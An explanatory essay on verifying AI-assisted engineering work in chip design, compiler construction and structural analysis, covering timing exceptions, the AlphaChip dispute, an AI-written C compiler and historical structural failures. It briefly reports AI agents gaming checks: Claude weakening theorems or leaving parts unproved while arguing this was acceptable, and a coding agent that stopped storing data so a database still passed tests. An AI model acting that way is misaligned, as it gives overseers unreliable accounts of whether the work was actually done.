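A specification might require a processor to run at one gigahertz on less than two watts. Engineers turn the specification into register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between the chip's registers (small storage cells) at each clock tick. A synthesis program converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them.

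Every part then needs a position. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order. Engineers or software first place the macros, large ready-made components such as memories. Software then places the gates, builds the network that distributes the clock signal and routes the wires.

Placing a chip's macros involves a lot of backtracking. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) describes human designers who place the macros, wait up to 72 hours for software to evaluate the result, and try again. They repeat this for months, and sometimes have to ask colleagues to change the RTL because no placement works well enough.

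Sign-off includes four main automatic checks.

| Check | What it compares | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Design rules | The shapes on each layer with the factory's limits on width and spacing | The factory should be able to make the shapes reliably |
| Layout against circuit | The circuit that the shapes form with the netlist | The layout has the intended parts and connections |
| Timing | The delay along each path with the time allowed for it | Signals arrive in time, if the allowed times are right |
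| Logical equivalence | The netlist with the RTL | Synthesis and later edits did not change the logic |

Logical equivalence checking is a kind of formal verification, but it proves only that the gates match the RTL. If the RTL reflects a misreading of the specification, the gates will contain the same error and still pass the check.

### A wrong chip that passes every check

The timing check calculates the slack on each path, or how much time is left over when the signal arrives. Suppose a chip's clock ticks every 1 nanosecond, and the slowest path through its multiplier takes 1.7 ns. The register that stores the answer also needs the signal to hold steady for 0.05 ns before the tick. If the multiplier has one tick to finish, then

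slack = 1 − 0.05 − 1.7 = −0.75 ns,

and the path fails.

The designers may have planned for this by keeping the multiplier's inputs fixed for two ticks and reading the answer only on the second. They tell the timing program so by writing a timing exception. It then allows two clock periods:

slack = 2 − 0.05 − 1.7 = +0.25 ns.

The path passes, and the chip works. Months later, an engineer speeds up the design by changing the RTL to start a new multiplication every tick and read the answer one tick later. She forgets to remove the exception. The true slack is now −0.75 ns, but the timing program still reports +0.25 ns.

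All four checks pass. The shapes obey the factory's rules, the layout matches the netlist, the netlist matches the new RTL, and the timing program applies the exception as written. Ordinary simulation of the RTL also passes, because it treats logic as instantaneous and shows the right product at every tick. But the real chip stores whatever the multiplier has produced after 1 ns, which will sometimes be wrong. The chip would need a clock period of at least 1.75 ns to be reliable, which limits it to about 570 megahertz instead of the specified 1,000.

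Engineers can try to catch this by simulating the finished gates with realistic delays, or by running a tool that tests whether the logic justifies each exception. Simulation with delays is slow, so they can try only some cases, and it will reveal the problem only if one of those cases uses the slow path. They can also check whether the reason for each exception still holds, but only someone who knows the reasons can do that.

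AI may make this kind of mistake harder to notice. In Semiconductor Engineering's *How AI Will Impact Chip Design And Designers*, Chuck Alpert of the design-software company Cadence includes timing constraints, which contain such exceptions, among the "fairly mundane" material that AI helps to write. If the same AI writes the RTL and the constraints, one misunderstanding could affect both, and the timing check would not reveal it.

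### Waivers and missing tests

Some design-rule violations are harmless, and engineers can waive them. Cheng and colleagues made a similar decision about a test design that had fewer than 200 spacing violations whichever method placed the macros. They traced these to a few memory pins under a blocked-off area, so they didn't count the violations against any method. Nobody was going to manufacture those layouts, so a wrong decision would have done little harm.

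On a real chip, the engineer has to know what each rule protects against, because one violation may slightly lower the share of working chips and another may cause a short circuit. Harmful violations are also easy to miss when they are rare, as are targets in baggage scans and mammograms, because an engineer who has found 199 violations harmless has little reason to expect the last one to be different.

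Engineers also decide what to test. They measure coverage, the share of a list of situations that their tests have exercised, but full coverage doesn't show how the design behaves in situations missing from the list. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that a product can fail when its parts interact in real use, even if every block is correct, coverage is complete and every formal proof succeeds. For example, the tests might cover a memory entering sleep mode and a processor writing to that memory, but not both at the same time.

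Such gaps are easy to leave because specialists divide the work. The chipmaker AMD points out in *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026) that no single engineer can keep every aspect of a modern chip in mind. An AI could be good at suggesting combinations the specialists overlooked, but testing them all is impossible, so someone would still have to know which ones customers are likely to produce.

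### Google's AI layouts and how to judge them

Two layouts can pass every check and still differ considerably in speed and power. Experts have argued for years about whether a Google AI system now called AlphaChip produces better layouts than older methods.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, which means that it learns by trial and error from a score. It places macros one at a time and receives its score at the end:

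score = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density,

where congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and λ and γ set how much each matters. The score is a quick estimate, because a full evaluation of every attempt would take far too long.

Mirhoseini and colleagues reported in 2021 that the system took less than six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. Their results for five blocks of a chip support "comparable" better than "superior". In all five blocks, the slowest path missed its deadline by less in the AI's layout than in the human one. But in three blocks, the total time by which paths missed their deadlines was larger in the AI's layout. The AI's layouts used less power in three blocks and less wire in three.

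In 2023, Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published a comparison in which AlphaChip did no better than established methods. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng's team had not run the method properly. They said the team had skipped pre-training, in which the AI practises on other chips. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They said Cheng's team had also used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on older manufacturing technologies.

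Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work for a revised version of their paper. They used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, ran about ten times as many experience-gathering processes as before, and did twice the suggested amount of training. They also added designs for a modern 7-nanometre technology, including BlackParrot, an open-source processor.

| Who or what placed the macros | AlphaChip's score, as a cost (lower is better) | Wire in the finished layout | Total missed time |
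|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.908 | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.3 m | 425 ns |
| Human experts | 1.186 | 6.5 m | 357 ns |

Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help, beat AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own score. The human layout scored worst of the three, but it used the least wire and came closest to meeting its timing deadlines. A commercial tool did better on both, using 6.1 metres of wire and missing its deadlines by a total of 240 ns.

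Results on other designs were more mixed. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the main measures in five of six cases with large designs, but AlphaChip had less total missed time than annealing in six of nine cases overall.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the score with the final measurements for 30 AI layouts of one small processor. From the correlations they report, choosing the better-scoring of two layouts would give the one with less wire about 70% of the time, but the one whose slowest path is faster only about half the time. All 30 layouts had fairly good scores, so the score may still be useful for rejecting bad layouts. Goldie and colleagues had called an earlier version of this analysis flawed.

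Google's strongest argument for AlphaChip is that it uses the layouts in its own AI chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10 layouts in one generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. They also describe a blind internal study from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied, but software licences prohibit Google from publishing such comparisons. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips.

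*Nature*, which published the 2021 paper, investigated the complaints and upheld the work in a 2024 addendum, but the critics have not accepted that. According to Cheng and colleagues, no outside group had published a successful reproduction by November 2025, and Google had still not released all of its data and code. *Communications of the ACM* quotes a placement researcher who called the San Diego group's attempt "a sincere best effort". The magazine also published a critique by Igor Markov. Goldie and colleagues say he did not disclose that he worked for a competitor and had co-written one of the papers he reviewed.

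The public evidence favours the critics, at least on designs that outsiders can test. Google's use of the layouts shows that they are good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have done worse. Both sides had highly skilled people, so a shortage of checking skill can't explain their disagreement. They needed the same designs, the same data and an agreed measure of quality.

Google's chip engineers took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even after it had begun to outperform human experts on the metrics, and Goldie and colleagues consider that caution reasonable. Running the AI again would not have been much of a check, because Cheng and colleagues found that one training run could succeed and another fail on the same machine with the same settings.

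### Unexplained shapes and overnight agents

An engineer can often see why a macro layout puts two connected memories side by side. The reasons for a design are harder to see in the radio circuits of Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University, which uses AI to choose the shapes of the metal structures that carry and filter the signal. Many of these shapes look random. They can outperform conventional designs, but Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them.

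Engineers can still check such a circuit by simulating its electromagnetic fields with separate software, then building and measuring it. But they have less idea what results to expect. They know that adding turns to an ordinary coil should raise its inductance, but can't make that kind of prediction for a shape that looks like a blot. They therefore depend more on someone specifying the right frequencies and temperatures to test.

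Companies now also sell AI agents that carry out long stretches of chip design on their own. The three leading design-software companies launched such agents at a conference in July (Burke, 2026, *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*). Synopsys claims its agent produces checked RTL up to 50 times faster. In September it announced a platform with seven specialised agents, and Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, expects the platform to be generally available by the end of the year. Cadence sells what Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026) calls a "fully autonomous virtual engineer".

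Siemens EDA's *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust*, a marketing article, gives an example in which an engineer asks an agent to characterise a library of standard gates, which means simulating how fast each gate is at different voltages and temperatures. She tells it to fix any problems itself because "I am going to bed and will not be available to answer any questions." Siemens says the job now takes days instead of weeks and that its established simulation software checks every decision the agent makes.

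The timing check relies on the library's gate speeds, so an error in them could affect every chip that uses the library. The simulator can confirm that a gate is fast enough at 0.9 volts, but it can't detect that the finished product will run at 0.8 volts, so an engineer has to get the voltage right beforehand.

In *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, Downing observes that the new agents "all answer to older tools". Those tools should catch broken design rules and missing wires. They help less with the multiplier, because an agent that has to eliminate every timing failure could either make the logic faster or add an exception to the constraints, and the timing check would pass either way. Engineers who use these agents should look closely at any change to the constraints, even when every check has passed.

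### Why so few chips work first time

Chipmakers find out fairly soon when their checks have missed something. If the first version of a chip has a serious fault, they have to revise it and manufacture it again, which they call a respin. Every two years, Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group survey engineers about how often the first version is good enough to go into production, known as first-silicon success. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of those working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, compared with 14.4% in 2024.

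| Survey | First-silicon success | How the survey found participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | Industry mailing lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry mailing lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | A commercial sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | A commercial sample provider |

The figures for 2020 and 2022 come from Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against comparing exact figures from before and after the survey method changed in 2024, so some of the fall between 2022 and 2024 may come from surveying different people. But first-silicon success also fell between the two surveys that used the old method, and between the two that used the new one.

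Of the 604 participants in the 2026 survey, 320 worked on custom chips and 284 worked on FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is only about 16 people.

Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants used AI in verification outside trials and pilot projects, though only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their work. Participants used it most to find the causes of errors, generate tests and analyse coverage.

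The survey does not show that chip engineers handed their checking to AI and then stopped catching faults. It did not test engineers' skill. It measured AI use for the first time in 2026, so nobody can tell whether success fell further where AI use had grown faster. It also defined AI broadly enough to include older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so the 82.8% may include engineers who have never used a language model in their tests.

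The fall from 32% to 24% also happened before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Chips have changed a lot since then. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* found that many participants were working on processors and AI accelerators, that software and safety requirements had made chips harder to check, and that most projects were behind schedule. Inexperience may be another cause. In *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Siemens EDA says the decline up to 2024 was especially marked among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own.

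Comparing heavy and light users of AI within the 2026 survey wouldn't settle the question either, because teams with the hardest chips may use the most AI. AI might also have prevented a steeper fall. Harry Foster, who runs the study, writes that it does not establish any single cause. He favours the explanation that checking now has to cover far more. This is plausible, but Siemens has a commercial interest in that explanation because it sells tools for checking.

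Some respins also have little to do with anyone's checking skill. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that engineers in the 2022 survey named logic errors as the leading cause of respins, followed by analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of manufactured chips that work). A better checker would probably catch more logic errors, but might do little about a factory's low yield.

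### Which skills chip engineers expect to need

People in the industry mostly expect knowledge of particular tools to matter less and product knowledge to matter more. Sathish Balasubramanian of Siemens said in Semiconductor Engineering's discussion that customers no longer want to hire tool experts and instead ask for domain experts, such as people who understand radios or processors. Kexun Zhang of ChipAgents, which makes AI agents for chip design, argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI's Impact On Engineering Jobs May Be Different Than Expected* that the industry needs some people who know the lower-level details but not many juniors who specialise in them.

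Andy Nightingale of Arteris, a chip-technology company, thinks someone will still have to do a sanity check because AI makes things up. He suggests the checker might be a mathematician who knows what the results should be but couldn't program the chip herself. She could catch a wrong formula in the RTL but would miss the multiplier's outdated timing exception, because the simulated results are correct and only the manufactured chip gives wrong ones. To catch it before manufacture, she would need to know what a timing exception does and why she should distrust this one.

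These are opinions, mostly from people whose companies sell AI tools or other chip-design products. They disagree about which engineers will struggle most. Nandan Nayampally of Baya Systems expects mid-level engineers to have the hardest time, because juniors will have grown up with AI and seniors understand the whole system. Daren McLearnon of Keysight worries more about juniors, and asks where experienced engineers will come from if companies automate entry-level jobs.

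Balasubramanian says AI can teach new engineers, so companies won't have to "waste" experienced ones on training them. None of the practitioners offers evidence that engineers who learn this way can find faults as well as their predecessors. Alpert expects that the juniors Cadence hires may no longer be experts in Tcl, the scripting language engineers use to control design tools and write timing constraints. They can ask an AI to write the scripts, but writing timing exceptions by hand is one way engineers have learned what can go wrong with them.

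## Who checks a compiler written by AI?

A compiler does for software roughly what synthesis does for a chip. It turns a description people can read into a much longer one they can't. Chip companies then run an equivalence check on the result, but most software teams simply trust the compiler.

Compilers also optimise, which means rewriting a program to run faster without changing what it does. A mistake in translating or optimising can cause a miscompilation, in which the compiler accepts a correct program and, without warning, produces instructions that do something else. Rereading the source code won't reveal the fault, which is in the machine instructions. These may run to millions of lines and may give wrong results only for certain inputs.

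### A shortcut that is nearly right

Division is one of a processor's slower operations, so compilers try to avoid it. Computers store whole numbers in binary, where moving every digit one place to the right halves a number, just as it divides a decimal number by ten. Replacing division by two with this right shift therefore looks like a safe optimisation.

| Number | Divided by 2 in C | Shifted right by one place |
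|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| −6 | −3 | −3 |
| −7 | −3 | −4 |

−7 divided by 2 is −3.5. Division in C drops the fraction and gives −3, but a right shift on ordinary machines rounds down. In eight binary digits, −7 is 11111001, and shifting it right one place while keeping the sign gives 11111100, which is −4.

The shortcut fails only for negative odd numbers. They make up a quarter of all the values a signed integer can take, but programs mostly halve counts and lengths, so ordinary tests might never include one. A correct compiler can still use the shift if it first adds 1 to negative numbers, which turns −7 into −6 and gives −3. A reviewer would need to know how C rounds to notice that this correction was missing.

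### Claude's C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how Carlini set 16 of Anthropic's Claude agents to write a C compiler from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux operating system for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

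Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He warned that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. Linux was too big to debug as a single test, since all 16 agents kept running into the same fault. So he wrote a program that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's. If Linux failed, the program compiled more of the files with GCC to narrow down the fault. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents had to look for those too.

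The finished compiler still relied on GCC for the code that starts Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Fixes and new features frequently broke things that had worked. Carlini wrote that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, and that he worried about programmers deploying software they had never personally verified.

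A report on the project's GitHub page showed that the compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen. Regehr (2026), a computer scientist whose research group built both generators, then ran YARPGen repeatedly, cut each failing program down to a few lines and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, he tested the compiler on about 200,000 new programs from each generator and found no miscompilations.

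If a share *p* of such programs still failed, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row would be

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 200,000 tests, that chance drops to 5% when *p* is about one in 67,000, so the remaining failure rate is probably below one in 67,000. The estimate holds only for programs like the ones the generators produce.

One of the 11 faults resembled the bad shift. The compiler had a fast method for signed division that works only for numbers up to 2,147,483,647, and it used this method on some unsigned numbers that can be about twice as large. Regehr thought most of the faults were the kind people make when they haven't read the C standard closely.

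Regehr didn't want to understand the compiler's code, but he needed to know C. Codex once tried to fix a fault that didn't exist. The shortened test program had undefined behaviour, meaning the C standard doesn't require any particular result. Regehr noticed and discarded the change. Someone who knew less about C might have accepted it.

AI-written compilers have become much cheaper since then. In August, *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (Cheng, 2026) reported a C compiler of about 250,000 lines that cost $44 in model charges. The compiler passed one complete test suite and most of the Csmith tests. The two compilers were given different tests, so their prices aren't directly comparable. But at $44, a company could have a compiler written for a single project, and that compiler would never get the years of use that have exposed faults in GCC.

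AI can also do the compiling itself. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether language models can replace the optimising part of a compiler for graphics processors. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) combines a language model with an ordinary compiler and relies on a testing agent to check the results. The paper acknowledges that tests can miss faults and leaves full verification to future work. Engineers can test an ordinary compiler once and then use it on thousands of programs, but when a model optimises each program afresh, they have a new result to check each time.

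### Comparing compilers on random programs

Csmith writes random C programs, each of which prints a number that summarises its final state. A tester compiles the same program with several compilers and compares the numbers. If one compiler's version prints a different number from the others, that compiler is probably at fault. The tester doesn't have to read any code or know the right answer. A random program that halved a negative odd number and used the result would expose the bad shift.

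The difficulty is writing programs with only one correct output. The version of the C standard that Csmith follows lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and Csmith has to avoid them all. Otherwise, two correct compilers could produce different outputs from the same program.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown faults found with Csmith over three years. Every compiler tested silently miscompiled some valid programs. Adding Csmith's random programs to the existing tests of GCC and LLVM, another widely used compiler, barely increased the share of the compilers' code that the tests exercised, even though they revealed faults the existing tests had missed. As with chips, coverage is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a compiler has been tested.

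The 2011 version of Csmith left out floating-point numbers, text strings, recursion and several other features, so it couldn't find faults in how compilers handle them. Comparing compilers also misses any mistake they all share. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, but AI-written compilers may be more closely related. Regehr points out that Codex's training data includes many C compilers, and Carlini's agents used GCC as their reference. If the same AI model wrote two companies' compilers, agreement between the compilers would be weaker evidence that both were right.

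AI now writes random testers too. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, May 2026) describes one that took three days to find 40 programs that ptxas, NVIDIA's low-level compiler, had miscompiled. Lebar never looked at the tester's code. He then had AI agents read LLVM's source code, and they reported nearly two faults a minute in the part that produces x86 instructions. The agents cost more than $10,000 in one afternoon.

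When he wrote the article, Lebar had examined only about a fifth of the x86 reports. Some of the agents' reports were wrong and many were minor, but one of the first 30 or so was alarming. LLVM could split a memory write that must happen all at once into two writes. Lebar thinks this would be harmless 99% of the time and corrupt data the rest, and that random testing would have struggled to find it. AI could find possible faults quickly, so the slow part was deciding which were real and serious. That may get easier too. Lebar added a few days later that a newer model seemed much better at filtering out minor reports.

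### Proving each rewrite correct

A tool called Alive2 checks one optimisation at a time. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that it compares a function before and after LLVM optimises it, and either proves that the change is allowed or gives an input for which it isn't. For the bad shift, Alive2 would search for a number *x* where *x*/2 and the shifted *x* differ. It could return −1, because −1/2 is 0 in C while the shift gives −1. If the compiler adds the correction first, no such number exists, and the proof covers all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit integer without trying them one by one.

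In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran the tool of the same name on LLVM's own tests, which LLVM seldom fails. Alive2 flagged 121 problems. About 15 came from faults in Alive2 itself or from tests that don't work with such a tool, and the team reported 47 new faults to LLVM's developers. Many of LLVM's tests compare the optimised code with text that a developer wrote in advance, so a test can pass even when the developer expected the wrong result.

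Some of the problems came from the specification, LLVM's manual, which didn't make clear how one instruction should treat a certain kind of invalid value. At least five readings were possible, and different parts of the compiler followed different ones, which caused real miscompilations. A proof tool can't determine which reading is right, so the developers had to discuss the options and choose. The project led to eight changes to the manual.

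Alive2 also leaves a lot unchecked. Lopes and colleagues tried it on the optimisations that LLVM made while compiling SQLite, a popular database program.

| Result for SQLite | Share of about 12,200 changed functions |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 19% |
| Found to be wrong | 0.3% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 18% |
| Used a feature Alive2 didn't support | 62% |

Alive2 follows loops for only a limited number of iterations, so it can miss faults even in code it supports. In a separate trial, it missed seven of 36 known LLVM faults. The researchers also found six faults that could have made the underlying proof software give wrong results. Later versions may do better, but engineers who rely on a tool like this still need to know what it did not check.

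### Proving the whole compiler correct

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers formally proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of every program. Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith for about six years of processor time and found none of the faults in its proved optimising stages that they had found in every other compiler. This is impressive evidence for proof, since the same method had found faults in the commercial compilers within hours.

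They did find faults in the parts that nobody had proved. Six were in the front end, the part that reads the source code. One made CompCert treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

Two other faults came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has no room for a number below −32,768. The description left out this limit, so the proof assumed a processor without it. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into the final binary, rejected the instruction before it could do any harm.

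### When AI writes the program and the proof

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler for a small language resembling Fortran. Claude wrote the compiler and about 31,000 lines of theorems and proofs in 34 days. Such proofs used to take experts years. The proof system Lean checked Claude's proofs, and Rinard didn't read the code they covered.

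Axon's optimisations are unproved, but each one must produce a certificate, a short argument that its rewrite preserves the program's meaning. A proved checker rejects any invalid certificate, and Axon then skips that rewrite. If an optimisation used the bad shift, the program would run a little slower but still give the right answer.

Rinard had to watch what Claude was proving. When a proof got difficult, Claude sometimes weakened the theorem, added assumptions or left part of it unproved and argued that this was acceptable. Lean can confirm that a weakened theorem is true, but not that it still covers what Rinard wanted proved.

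Claude also wrote the parts that no proof covers, including the definition of the source language. Rinard scanned these and judged them "broadly plausibly correct". Rinard later had AI agents test the compiler at random and repair the bugs they found (*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, 2026).

| Unproved part of Axon | Approximate lines | Faults found by random tests |
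|---|---|---|
| Definition of the source language | 200 | Not a target of the tests |
| Description of the processor | 500 | 2, one shared with the printer |
| Printer that writes out the instructions | 580 | 4, one shared with the description |
| Parser that reads the source code | 650 | 2, one of them harmless |

In the first half hour, 82% of 8,200 random instruction sequences exposed a fault in the printer or the processor description. For example, the description put negative floating-point numbers in the wrong order. Real programs would probably fail much less often, because the tests deliberately used many extreme values, and all 24 of Rinard's benchmark programs had eventually run correctly. The agents fixed the faults and updated the affected proofs for about $19, and another 4,600 tests then found no faults.

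Random tests exposed faults within minutes that scanning the code had missed. But those tests could check the processor description against a real processor. There is nothing equivalent to check the source language's definition against, because it specifies what programs should do.

AI-written proofs have since grown too long for anyone to read. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. The security firm Zellic is also working on verifying compiled programs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that verifying the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler, although the proof still depends on an accurate description of the processor. Chlipala (2026), in *Automatic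 Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs*, presents a tool that can prove, without hints, that a compiler for an unfamiliar language is correct.

### Judging the specification

These proofs reduce how much output people have to read, but someone still has to decide what to prove. In Python, whole-number division rounds down, so −7 divided by 2 gives −4 and the plain shift is correct. If an AI carried that rule into the definition of C, it could prove the faulty compiler correct. A reviewer would have to spot one wrong line in the definition, which would take the same knowledge of rounding as finding the error in the machine code.

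A specification can also be true but too weak. Two of Axon's main theorems apply only if the compiler produces output, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy both. Rinard's design therefore includes a third theorem, which guarantees an output for every well-formed program. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a compression program with a proof that decompressing any compressed data returns the original. That property is essential, but a program that copied its input without compressing it would also have it. Lorica also recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed every test.

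Sometimes there is no specification to start from. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, note that Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever its main interpreter, CPython, does. They had Claude copy 4,071 of CPython's functions into Lean and test each copy against the original before proving anything about it. Stating exactly what each function does led to 418 fault reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. But a faithful copy of a program also copies its mistakes, so someone has to decide which odd behaviours are faults and which ones users depend on.

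People may not be good at this kind of judgement. The programmers in Kaufman's study missed about half of the incorrect AI-written statements. Specialists might do better at judging a compiler's specification, but nobody seems to have tested them.

The people who checked these compilers were all specialists. Regehr's group had built the random testers, Lebar had worked on compilers for a decade, and Rinard had published the idea behind Axon's certificates in 1999. They could leave most of the code unread because they already knew where compilers go wrong. None of these cases shows whether a graduate who had only approved AI-written specifications could do the same.

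Without practice, engineers could lose the skill of judging specifications, just as they could lose the skill of sizing a beam. According to Willison's summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), LLVM creator Chris Lattner argues in a review that design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over implementation. But AI is also taking over some of the design. Claude wrote the first definition of Axon's source language from a single prompt, so even Rinard got little practice at writing one.

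## How do engineers catch faults in structural and mechanical designs?

Engineers analyse a model of a building or a bracket because nobody can define the real object as completely as a written definition describes a programming language, which is what a proof about a compiler relies on. A design that passes every test in the model is safe only if the model matches the real thing, so checking the design includes checking the model.

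### Tidy results from a wrong model

For anything complicated, engineers usually turn to finite element analysis. The software divides the structure into many small pieces, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. The engineer enters the material and thickness of each element, the loads, and the way the supports hold the structure. The software then solves

K u = F,

where F lists the loads, K describes how stiffly the elements resist movement, and u is the unknown movement of every node. From the movements it works out the stresses.

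Analysis software can solve the equations even when the model is wrong. It will usually fail if the structure has too few supports to hold it in place, but it can't detect that a support the engineer entered as rigid will actually rotate. Engineers can make the results more accurate by using a finer mesh of smaller elements, but this doesn't correct a wrong support. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, explains that the calculated stresses only roughly balance the loads and that a finer mesh reduces the mismatch.

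Take a beam 8 m long on simple supports, which hold up its ends but let them rotate. It carries 20 kN on every metre, or about two tonnes. The bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam, is greatest in the middle:

wL²/8 = 20 × 8² / 8 = 160 kNm.

If someone models the ends as fixed, so that they can't rotate, the software reports

wL²/24 = 20 × 8² / 24 = 53 kNm,

a third of the true value. A beam sized for 53 kNm would reach its limit at a third of the load it has to carry.

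| | Simple supports (real) | Fixed ends (modelled) |
|---|---|---|
| Upward force at each support | 80 kN | 80 kN |
| Moment in the middle | 160 kNm | 53 kNm |
| Moment at each end | 0 | 107 kNm, bending the other way |
| Sag in the middle, as a share of the real value | 100% | 20% |

The upward forces are correct in both columns, so the faulty model would pass Hanson's check that they add up to the weight of the building. Other questions on his list would expose the fault. He tells engineers to compare the bent shape and the pattern of moments with what they expected, and to check that the connections in the analysis match the ones on the drawings. An engineer who knows that a simple support doesn't resist moment should notice that the model shows 107 kNm at the end of a simply supported beam.

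Many real connections are somewhere between fully fixed and completely free. For these, Hanson suggests analysing both extremes and designing for the worse result. The 8 m beam would then need to resist 160 kNm in the middle and 107 kNm at the ends. The calculation takes a minute, but an engineer will only think to do it if she suspects that the supports matter.

### Three failures from before AI

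In August 1991, crews in a Norwegian fjord were lowering the concrete base of Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform, so that they could fit its deck. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes how a wall gave way when the base was about 5 m short of the planned depth. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and imploded, at a total cost of about $700 million.

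The wall enclosed one of the small triangular spaces between the base's round flotation cells, which seawater filled, pressing on the walls. The finite element analysis underestimated the shear force (the force that tries to slide one part of a wall past the next) at the ends of the wall. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, puts the error at 47%. A second program overestimated how much shear the wall could resist.

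The software tested several thousand places on the structure under several hundred load combinations, then picked the critical places for engineers to check by hand. Because of the two errors, it never picked the ends of these walls. The project's formal quality assurance also missed the errors.

The designers needed a hand calculation at a location the software had not chosen. Under uniform water pressure, each end of a straight wall carries half the force on it, so a rough estimate of the shear is no harder than the one for the beam. However, the strength formula in the building code predicted that the wall would fail only under 120 m of water. The wall should have withstood 105 m but failed at 65 m, so an engineer who got the shear right and then trusted the formula could still have approved it.

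Lost gas production was costing perhaps $1 million a day, and finding the flaws in the software would have taken a long time. Engineers therefore designed the replacement by hand, using the slide-rule methods of 20 years earlier. By the time the new computer results were ready, they had finished the design and builders had completed most of the structure. This was possible only because some engineers could still do the work without the software. Ivar (1997), in a SINTEF paper on the accident, calls for more teaching of basic structural mechanics and for automatic warnings in commercial software.

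The engineers of the Hartford arena roof had several warnings before it collapsed under snow in 1978. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) reports that their computer model left out the smaller bars that were supposed to brace the roof's long struts and applied loads only at the main joints, so it could not show the struts buckling. While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors reported that parts of it sagged too much. After jacks had lifted it into place, it sagged twice as much as the model had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences were to be expected. A subcontractor then had to recut the supports for the outside panels because the frame had bent too far for them to fit.

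A simple proportion would have cast doubt on the engineers' reply. The frame weighed 23 pounds per square foot instead of the estimated 18. Because sag grows in proportion to load, the extra weight explains about 28% more sag, not 100% more, so the frame had to be much less stiff than the model.

Nobody redid the analysis after that measurement, and the city did not require the outside review it usually demanded for projects of this size. The roof fell a few hours after 5,000 basketball fans had gone home. Investigators disagreed about which part failed first, but two of the three investigations blamed gross design errors.

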